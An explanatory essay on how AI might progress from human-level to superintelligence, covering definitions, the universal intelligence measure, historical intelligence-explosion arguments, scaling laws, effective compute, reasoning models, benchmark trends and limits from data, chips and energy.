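# From human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of agents and recursive self-improvement

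## What separates human-level AI from superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the range of mental work that a person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system well beyond that. Mathematicians and philosophers have speculated since at least the 1960s about how AGI might lead to ASI, though for most of that time no machine came close to either. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to reach human-level AI in the coming decade, so it is worth asking how far above the human level such systems could go, and by what means.

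### The two thresholds

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defines an AGI as a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman in only one domain, so neither is an ASI.

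One reason to compare a machine with groups rather than with the cleverest individual is that a single ASI might run as millions of copies at once, and it is hard to say whether that is one mind or many. Requiring an ASI to outperform any human collective avoids that question, but the standard then depends on what tools and how much time the people have. People with better tools can do more, and people with unlimited time could in principle match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it for the answer.

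The report therefore limits the human experts in its comparison to the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of them, well coordinated and working on one problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. A group that size is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. With 30,000 experts, the ASI would have to better 300,000 person-years of skilled work in about a year.

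This standard is more demanding than the top level of an earlier DeepMind scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. A system at that level outperforms every individual human but could still fall short of ASI in the newer sense. Genewein and colleagues also considered an even higher bar, under which a system is an ASI only once a large group of humans can add nothing to its performance. They set it aside, in part because people working with strong AI might keep adding something for a long time. Nobody could stage the contest they settled on. It defines the size of the gap, but judging whether a real system had crossed it would require indirect evidence.

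### Why present systems blur the line

The lower threshold, human-level AI, is hard to define precisely. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. Using the median person as the reference partly addresses this, but someone still has to choose which people and which tasks to include. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg treats the human level as a range. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from full AGI, which can also achieve exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories.

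A bigger problem is that AI systems' abilities are "jagged", meaning that they are excellent at some things people find hard and poor at some things people find easy. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this in standard deviations from a human average. In its worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics competition, roughly the top 3%. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 below the ordinary human average, roughly the bottom 16%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above those averages, so both scores rose and the gap between them narrowed. The example was meant to illustrate the method, and two tests are far too few to establish a trend.

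*A Definition of AGI* (2025), a wider survey of abilities, found similar results. It compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains, using tests adapted from psychology. GPT-4 reached 27% of this standard and GPT-5 reached 57%, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness. AI's strongest abilities have improved enormously since then. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's manuscripts from autumn 2026 on the breakdown of solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and on the falsity of the exponential time hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain computations are. Yet the same report still lists clear weaknesses in continual learning (learning after training ends), very long tasks and robust planning.

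*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes a profile in which a system beats the human median on all ten of the paper's cognitive faculties. A system passes a test of that kind only when its weakest faculty is good enough, and by then its strongest faculties may be far above any human's. The first AGI will therefore not resemble an average person, and it will already be part of the way from AGI to ASI when it qualifies.

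*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that AGI has no clear finish line and recommends that governments watch for specific dangerous capabilities instead. It keeps the term "superintelligence" because it considers that term clearer. This seems partly right, since a vague threshold for AGI does not make the threshold for superintelligence equally vague. But capabilities could still be uneven at that level, and people could disagree about whether a system that outperforms every research institute in chemistry but cannot plan a long project meets a definition based on "virtually all tasks".

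### Intelligence as a continuum

A mathematical definition that makes no reference to humans underlies these working definitions. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of the phrase mathematically.

An agent takes actions, and an environment returns observations and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. Almost any game, test or job fits this scheme. The agent's score is its average reward over every environment that a computer program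 could describe, with the simpler environments weighted more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't be averaged equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

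The measure gives sensible results in simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, scores almost zero, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that records which actions have worked scores higher.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It starts by assuming it could be in any computable environment, and gives the simpler ones a higher probability. It updates those probabilities with each observation, and always takes the action with the greatest expected long-run reward. No agent can get a higher weighted average across all environments, though some can do better in particular ones.

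Nobody can build AIXI or calculate the score exactly. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program that might give the same description, which means knowing which of those programs would ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) looks for a practical test, since the measure is computable only in the limit. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for only linear gains in intelligence.

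The measure is useful mainly for showing intelligence as a continuum on which the human level is not a special point. Legg and Hutter could not say where people would fall on it. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling the senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might outscore people.

There are serious objections to using the measure to compare agents. Their ranking can change with the reference computer used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. An average over all computable worlds may also be the wrong standard for a system that has to be useful in this one. These objections do little to weaken the more modest claim that no known principle limits intelligence to the human level. But that claim doesn't address the resources needed to exceed that level, which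 are the subject of most of the disagreement.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that machines might pass straight through the human level is much older than the measure. The statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good inferred that there would "unquestionably" follow an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. In the same passage, reproduced in *Technological Singularity*, he put the odds of such a machine before the year 2000 at better than even, a forecast that failed. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, also expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that has aged very well.

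Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, quantified the idea and introduced the step from individual to community. His later milestones are a machine with about the problem-solving ability of one human in certain fields, then a machine equal to the whole computer science community, then one with many times that capacity. Going from the first to the second might take ten years and would mostly involve making ten thousand copies. After that, a feedback loop begins. Solomonoff assumed that human computer scientists halved the cost of computing every four years, so adding an equal number of artificial ones would cut the halving time to two years, and adding more would cut it further. With a modest yearly budget, his equations reach infinity after about eleven years. He did not accept that result, since infinity in science usually means that the equations are no longer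 valid, and instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is strongest on work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it is not necessarily faster.

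The third form, quality, is the hardest to define because it can look like speed. A person with enough paper and time could in principle follow the steps of any computer program by hand. The definition therefore depends on what a person can do in practice, which excludes any method that would take them a billion years. Solomonoff had already touched on the difference between the second and third forms in an afterthought to his essay, which rates two experts inside one head above two who share a room. Two scientists can exchange only what they can put into words, while the parts of one large machine can share everything.

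### What software can do that brains cannot

An AI system is a program plus stored numbers, which gives it several advantages over brains. The most important is probably that it can be copied. A person takes decades to train, and their expertise is lost when they die. Training the first very capable machine is expensive, but as Solomonoff pointed out, the next one costs little, because the contents of the first machine's memory can be copied directly into it. Operators can also pause a program, back it up and start more copies when there is more work.

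Speed is another difference. According to Shortform's summary of Bostrom's book, nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second and neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while electronic signals travel at close to 300 million metres per second. Signal speed is a poor guide to speed of thought, because the brain does a great deal in parallel. But engineers can add hardware to make a program think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once, which nobody can do for a brain.

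Genewein and colleagues describe several more advantages that AI systems have over human minds. Language models can take in multiple books in seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person can. Copies of the same system can pool their experience, including the numerical adjustments by which a network learns, so one copy can acquire what another has learned without being taught. This sharing has limits, because a copy can't always tell what caused what from a record of someone else's actions. Unlike a human mind, a program can also move to a faster or more efficient computer.

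All of these advantages grow as computers improve. People also benefit from better computers, but much less. But brains may be more energy-efficient in principle, because they compute with analogue signals. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has also argued that because speech conveys information so slowly, people have to form deep, compact models of the world and of each other, which machines that communicate faster may never need to form. Training on human writing seems to give AI some of those models, though it's unclear whether that is enough.

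The list mainly supports two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Faster hardware leads fairly directly to speed superintelligence, and copying with shared experience provides the raw material for collective superintelligence. Nothing on the list guarantees quality superintelligence, because if a system has a blind spot, a million fast copies of it will have the same one.

### Four routes and three shapes of growth

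Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI. The first is scaling, in which developers keep increasing computing power, model size and the amount of data. The second is a paradigm shift, in which researchers find a new basic design or training method that can do what the present one cannot. The third is a collective of human-level agents that divide up work and achieve together what none could alone. The fourth is recursive self-improvement, an old idea of Good's, in which AI helps develop better AI faster, and that better AI speeds up development further.

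The four routes can run at the same time and reinforce each other. For instance, more computing power allows more agents, and some of those agents can look for new designs. Only scaling has a long enough record to base a forecast on.

How quickly any of this would happen depends on the type of growth. Linear growth adds a fixed amount each year. Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage, so each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the quantity, as in Solomonoff's feedback, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the table, all three start at a value of 1 and an initial growth rate of 10% a year.

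| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The exponential column doubles about every seven years. The hyperbolic column doubles after five years, again after two and a half, again after one and a quarter, and becomes infinite in year ten. No real quantity can become infinite, so something must slow the growth before then, and a hyperbolic curve can describe only a limited period. The early rows matter more for forecasting. After two years the two columns differ by about 2%, which measurement error could easily hide. Real AI progress is even more difficult to forecast because research also tends to get harder as it advances, and Genewein and colleagues warn that it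 is difficult to tell at the outset whether this slowing effect will outweigh the acceleration.

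## Scaling: what more computing power buys

Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, has grown steadily for at least a decade, which makes scaling the easiest of the four routes to forecast. Money and better chips increase compute, more compute makes a system's predictions more accurate, and more accurate predictions are supposed to bring new abilities. Researchers can measure the first step in this forecast fairly well but the last one badly.

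### Effective compute

Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends. The amount of computation that chips deliver per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Multiplied, these two imply that compute grows 3.75-fold a year, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. The third trend is rising algorithmic efficiency, which means that developers need less compute to reach the same performance. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that set a record at recognising images, has since fallen about threefold a year.

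The product of all three is called effective compute. A laboratory that makes its methods three times as efficient gains about as much as one that buys three times as many chips. With these figures, effective compute grows 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year, which the DeepMind report rounds down to ten. The report also cites a later estimate by Ho and colleagues (2025) of about sixfold algorithmic gains a year, which would raise the growth in effective compute to 22.5 times a year.

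| What keeps growing | Per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and spending only | 3.75× | 740× | 550,000× |
| Hardware and algorithms (3×), spending flat | 4.5× | 1,800× | 3.4 million× |
| All three, rounded down | 10× | 100,000× | 10 billion× |
| All three, algorithms at 3× | 11.25× | 180,000× | 32 billion× |
| All three, algorithms at 6× | 22.5× | 5.8 million× | 33 trillion× |

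The choice between threefold and sixfold makes a 32-fold difference after five years and a thousandfold difference after ten. Even if each of the three factors is only 20% higher than its estimate, effective compute will be about 15 times the forecast after five years and about 240 times after ten. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but the ten-year column is still at best a rough order of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues put tenfold at the low end of published estimates.

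Multiplying the factors also assumes they are independent, which they probably are not. Many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each input. It might save 10% in a training run of 10^20 operations and make training four times as efficient at 10^25. If compute stopped growing, some of the algorithmic gains would stop too.

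An experiment on small models is at least consistent with this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, which is well below both threefold and sixfold. The low figure may reflect the small scale, the easy tests, or better methods that the leading laboratories keep secret. Much of what people call "algorithmic" progress seems to consist of choosing better text.

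Growth in effective compute makes existing abilities cheaper, even if it produces no new ones. Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work to fall by a factor of at least four each year, even if spending stops growing. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. The price of reaching a fixed test score has recently fallen faster, by a factor of five to thirteen a year, partly because of competition between sellers.

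### From compute to prediction error

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) throughout an enormous body of text. Its error, or "loss", depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gives that token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example the perplexity is 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

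Since about 2020, researchers have found that loss falls along smooth curves as models and datasets grow. A formula fitted to such results is called a scaling law, and the usual form is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers estimate the constants by training many models and fitting the curve to the results. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from having too little data. E is the error that remains however large the model and dataset become, because text is partly unpredictable.

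The compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training data. Extra compute is usually best used to increase both. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, outperformed larger models that had trained on too little data for their size.

Suppose the floor is 1.70, the size term 0.10, the data term 0.15 and both exponents 0.3. These numbers are illustrative but not unrealistic. Adding the floor and the two terms gives a loss of 1.95. A developer with ten times the compute can make the model and the dataset each about 3.16 times larger, since 3.16 × 3.16 is about 10. Each term then shrinks by a factor of 3.16^0.3, or about 1.41, so the two together fall from 0.25 to about 0.18. The new loss is about 1.88, which is less than 4% lower.

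The next tenfold increase would remove only 0.05. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about a hundredfold increase in compute, and halving it again takes another hundredfold. Exponential growth in compute therefore produces steadily shrinking gains on this measure. These figures are for a fixed training method, and a better method in effect lowers A and B.

Models of very different ability can differ little in loss, as OpenAI's own record shows. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed collection of text, which was OpenAI's own code according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).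 A model at about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1) started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the record as evidence that pretraining can still bring improvement, which seems right, especially as the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

### Why lower error is not the same as more ability

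Pachocki sees prediction as the main source of a model's intelligence, and the later stages of training as mostly harnessing that intelligence. There is good reason to expect some connection between prediction and intelligence, because to reliably predict the next line of a correct proof, a model needs something close to the ability to write that line.

But loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on difficult reasoning, and an improved model raises the probability it gives the right answer on those tokens from one half to nearly 1. That would be a large gain in reasoning, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.69/100, or about 0.007. A model could achieve the same reduction by becoming slightly better at punctuation and common phrases.

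A model can also be more capable than its perplexity suggests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Nobody would build such a model except to game the measure, but subtler differences between models could also distort comparisons of their perplexity.

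Abilities also seem to appear at a different pace from improvements in loss. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, at which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. If abilities usually appear this way, a smooth scaling law is a poor guide to what the next model can do, and a superhuman ability could appear with little warning.

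Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If a problem has 20 steps and one mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the whole problem about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. The model's skill at each step improves gradually, but a graph of solved problems stays near zero and then rises steeply. Scoring each step separately, or giving partial credit, makes many such jumps disappear.

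Genewein and colleagues accept the scoring argument for at least some of the apparent jumps, but nobody has shown that it explains all of them, and simple scaling laws do sometimes break down. Even if skill improves gradually, usefulness can arrive suddenly, because a proof with one wrong step is not a proof and most valuable work is similarly all-or-nothing. Someone trying to anticipate superintelligence could still see this coming by measuring performance on the individual steps, which should improve before the whole task starts to succeed. OpenAI's threshold of 0.76 for new mathematics was identified after the event from one company's record, so it may not be much help in predicting where the next threshold lies.

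### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers now use large amounts of compute in two other ways that the formula above doesn't describe. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The second is test-time compute, which is used while the model is answering, either on a longer chain of written reasoning or on many separate attempts. Models learn to make good use of a long chain of reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. According to Genewein and colleagues, the training stages after general pretraining have begun to match and exceed it in compute.

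The best evidence that this has worked comes from models with about the same pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a conventional model, and o1, which was trained to reason at length, both have a loss near 0.904. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Anthropic scores GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5 on its internal capability index. The later o3 has roughly the same loss and scores 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

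The research group Epoch AI publishes a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The published scores allow some rough comparisons between closely related models that do different amounts of reasoning. In the first three rows below, the second model was trained to reason at length. The other rows compare OpenAI's standard models with the "Pro" versions, which use more compute on each answer.

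| Models compared | First score | Second score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 133.12 | 139.72 | 6.60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 135.16 | 136.19 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking (July 2025) | 139.03 | 144.77 | 5.74 |
| o3 and o3-pro | 147.06 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 150.00 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.31 | 155.07 | 1.76 |
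| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 156.49 | 158.55 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 158.67 | 161.71 | 3.04 |

Teaching a model to reason usually helped a lot, although Google's early attempt gained only one point. Adding more compute per answer to a model that already reasons has helped much less. The Pro versions' gains equalled between about one and eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The gains seem to have grown with each generation since GPT-5, but the margins of error overlap, so this is only suggestive.

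Some of the flattening follows from probability. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, ten attempts give it about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give it about 63%. If it never solves the problem, more attempts don't help. Even when some attempts succeed, something has to pick out the correct one. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, and a good set of tests can often do it in programming. Without such a check, the usual substitute is to take the most common answer. But if 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

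Reinforcement learning has a related weakness, in that a long attempt at a problem may reveal only whether it succeeded, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token. Almost all the compute is wasted when almost every attempt fails, and the model has little left to learn when nearly all of them succeed. Developers therefore need a pretrained model good enough to succeed sometimes, and a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty with answers they can check.

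How good the pretrained model has to be is an important open question. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough, and that further training could turn them into a superhuman AI researcher. Pachocki's emphasis on pretraining suggests otherwise. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows that training after pretraining can add a great deal of ability, but that was the first time anyone had done such training on a large scale, and the easiest gains may have come first.

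### How fast the best models have improved

Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best models without such reasoning had been improving by about 6 points a year. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 and OpenAI's largest model at the time, gives an idea of what pretraining alone could then do. It scored nearly 9 points above GPT-4o. Two months earlier, o1 had scored about 14 points above GPT-4o with no improvement in pretraining loss.

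In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and says only that the two "roughly" coincide. In a third study, Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of ability and found an acceleration in three of the measures. The curve that best predicted data left out of the fitting was two straight lines with a break between them. So the record up to that point looks like one change of speed, and gives no particular support to the hyperbolic growth that some theories of self-improvement predict.

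More recent scores are above Epoch's trend line. Extended to mid-November 2026, the trend gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Epoch scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, at 174. One model at the edge of the range isn't enough to establish a new trend. Epoch also revises its scores as new results come in, so a comparison between an older trend and a newer score can be off by a point or more.

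A straight line on this index is also hard to interpret. Effective compute has grown exponentially while the score has grown linearly, so at tenfold growth a year, each tenfold increase has added about 14 points. Returns are diminishing if every point has the same value, but the 14 points that separate a model that fails at research mathematics from one that succeeds may matter far more than the 14 before them. An index built from benchmarks can't show whether underlying ability is growing linearly or exponentially.

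The single number also doesn't show how uneven the models are. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but higher in software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a trial in which Epoch gave six models, including the two that top the index, tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

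### How much of the progress came from compute

The rise in scores could come mostly from larger training runs or from better use of them. Until late 2026 outsiders had to guess, because the leading companies keep the size of their training runs secret. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave part of the answer for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He reported that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in its models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all others at release, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

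The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" does not rule out the company's largest models having used more. The disclosure also covers only Anthropic, which may train more efficiently than its rivals. Still, the disclosure is hard to reconcile with the idea that each advance requires a much larger training run than the last.

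It also affects the estimates of effective compute. Analysts estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency by taking the observed improvement in models and subtracting the part they attribute to additional compute. If they overestimated how fast training compute grew, they underestimated how fast algorithms improved. Kaplan's statement therefore makes the sixfold estimate somewhat more believable than the threefold one, at least for recent years.

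Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, often thousands, and each experiment uses compute, so part of the "algorithmic" factor in effective compute itself comes from compute. A company could keep the size of its final training run constant and still need a growing stock of chips to discover how to train the next model.

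### Is intelligence just search?

A more general argument for scaling doesn't rely on any measured curve. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from decades of AI research that two general methods that make use of more computation, search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the subject. Learning can be seen as a search through possible models of the world, and planning as a search through possible futures. If intelligence is fundamentally a kind of search, then more compute would increase intelligence by allowing more search.

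Genewein and colleagues use chess, the standard example, to show what is wrong with the simple version of the argument. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering about 35^8 sequences, or more than two trillion. Deep Blue could examine some 200 million positions a second, so a full search to that depth would have taken it about three hours per move. Ten times the computing power would not have let it search even one move deeper in the same time, because each additional move multiplies the work by 35.

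Chess programs avoid this by skipping most of the possibilities. Once a program has found a good reply to a move, it can often reject that move without examining the other replies. If it always examined the best moves first, this trick would reduce the two trillion sequences to about three million, which Deep Blue could have searched in a fraction of a second. But a program needs some idea of which moves are good, both to examine the best ones first and to judge the positions where its search stops, which is almost always before the end of the game.

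The same is true of many other problems. If each additional element doubles the number of possibilities, then ten billion times as much compute, which is a decade's growth at the DeepMind report's rate, lets brute force handle only about 33 more elements. Good heuristics and approximate solutions can help far more with such problems than raw computing power does.

This refutes the claim that compute automatically becomes intelligence, but it does less damage to Sutton's view, because he gave learning as much weight as search. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned which moves were good by playing against itself, without studying human games. It then beat Stockfish, the strongest conventional program of the time, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. It needed far less search during a game because it had already used a great deal of compute in training. Its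 designers still had to find a learning method that could turn compute into judgement, and chess provided a perfect simulator and an unambiguous winner, neither of which is available for much of what a superintelligence would have to do.

Good methods are therefore best seen as multiplying the effect of compute, which fits Kaplan's account of recent progress. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless think that scaling might be enough once human-level AI exists, because millions of such systems, each running much faster than a person, would arguably be a step beyond AGI. In their view, the most important question is whether compute can keep growing through that many orders of magnitude.

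## What could stop scaling: data, chips, energy and money

Training a larger model takes more data, chips, electricity and money, and a shortage of any one could limit scaling. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each physical input would allow by 2030. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
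|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about as large a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

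Construction since then is roughly on course for this. Lee (2025) expected one Microsoft site to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027 (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A three-month run there would use about 1.4 × 10^28 operations. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring a three-month run to about 1.5 × 10^29 operations.

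Developers may not choose to train anything so large. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took only about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies also use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

### Data

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expected that to grow by only about 50% by 2030. Demand for data grows much faster, because developers usually divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. If compute grows fourfold each year, the data they need roughly doubles each year. At that rate, their needs would exceed a stock ten times larger than they need now in little more than three years.

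Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that training sets would match the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, but there is little sign of a shortage so far. Cotra and Denain analysed the pretraining loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026 and found that the loss had fallen faster since early 2026 than before. A serious lack of good text would probably have slowed the decline.

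Images, audio and video might triple the available data. Text written by AI could add far more, though early results were discouraging. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and the models got steadily worse. Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one sentence in a million, a model that has learned that frequency perfectly will still omit the fact from a million sentences of output about 37% of the time. A model trained only on output that omits the fact can't learn it.

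Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that the damage comes from discarding the original data. When they added each generation's output to the real text instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. This shows that synthetic text need not do harm, but it helps only if it contains something the model has not already learned.

A reliable check can supply that, because developers can train the next model on only the answers that pass. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, 200 attempts will yield about four correct solutions. A successor trained on many such solutions should succeed more often and may begin to solve problems that the earlier model could not. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, which used search to improve on the moves its neural network proposed, then trained the network on the improved moves. They also mention one batch of hundreds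 of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many with proofs that a computer can check, which gives an idea of how much reliable new text a model can produce.

Most subjects have no such checker. Simulations and conversations with users can provide some of the missing feedback, but a simulation is only as accurate as its model of the world. Genewein and colleagues expect data to slow progress rather than stop it, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also calls the shortage surmountable. Developers seem likely to overcome it in mathematics and programming, where they can use compute to generate data, but this is much less certain in law or management.

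### Chips, memory and the links between them

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which holds the numbers close by. Advanced packaging joins the two. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the scarcest of the three in late 2024 and early 2025, but memory then took its place and will probably stay scarce through 2027. Advanced logic is likely to become a more serious constraint over the next few years. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) also describes high-bandwidth memory as starting to become a bottleneck.

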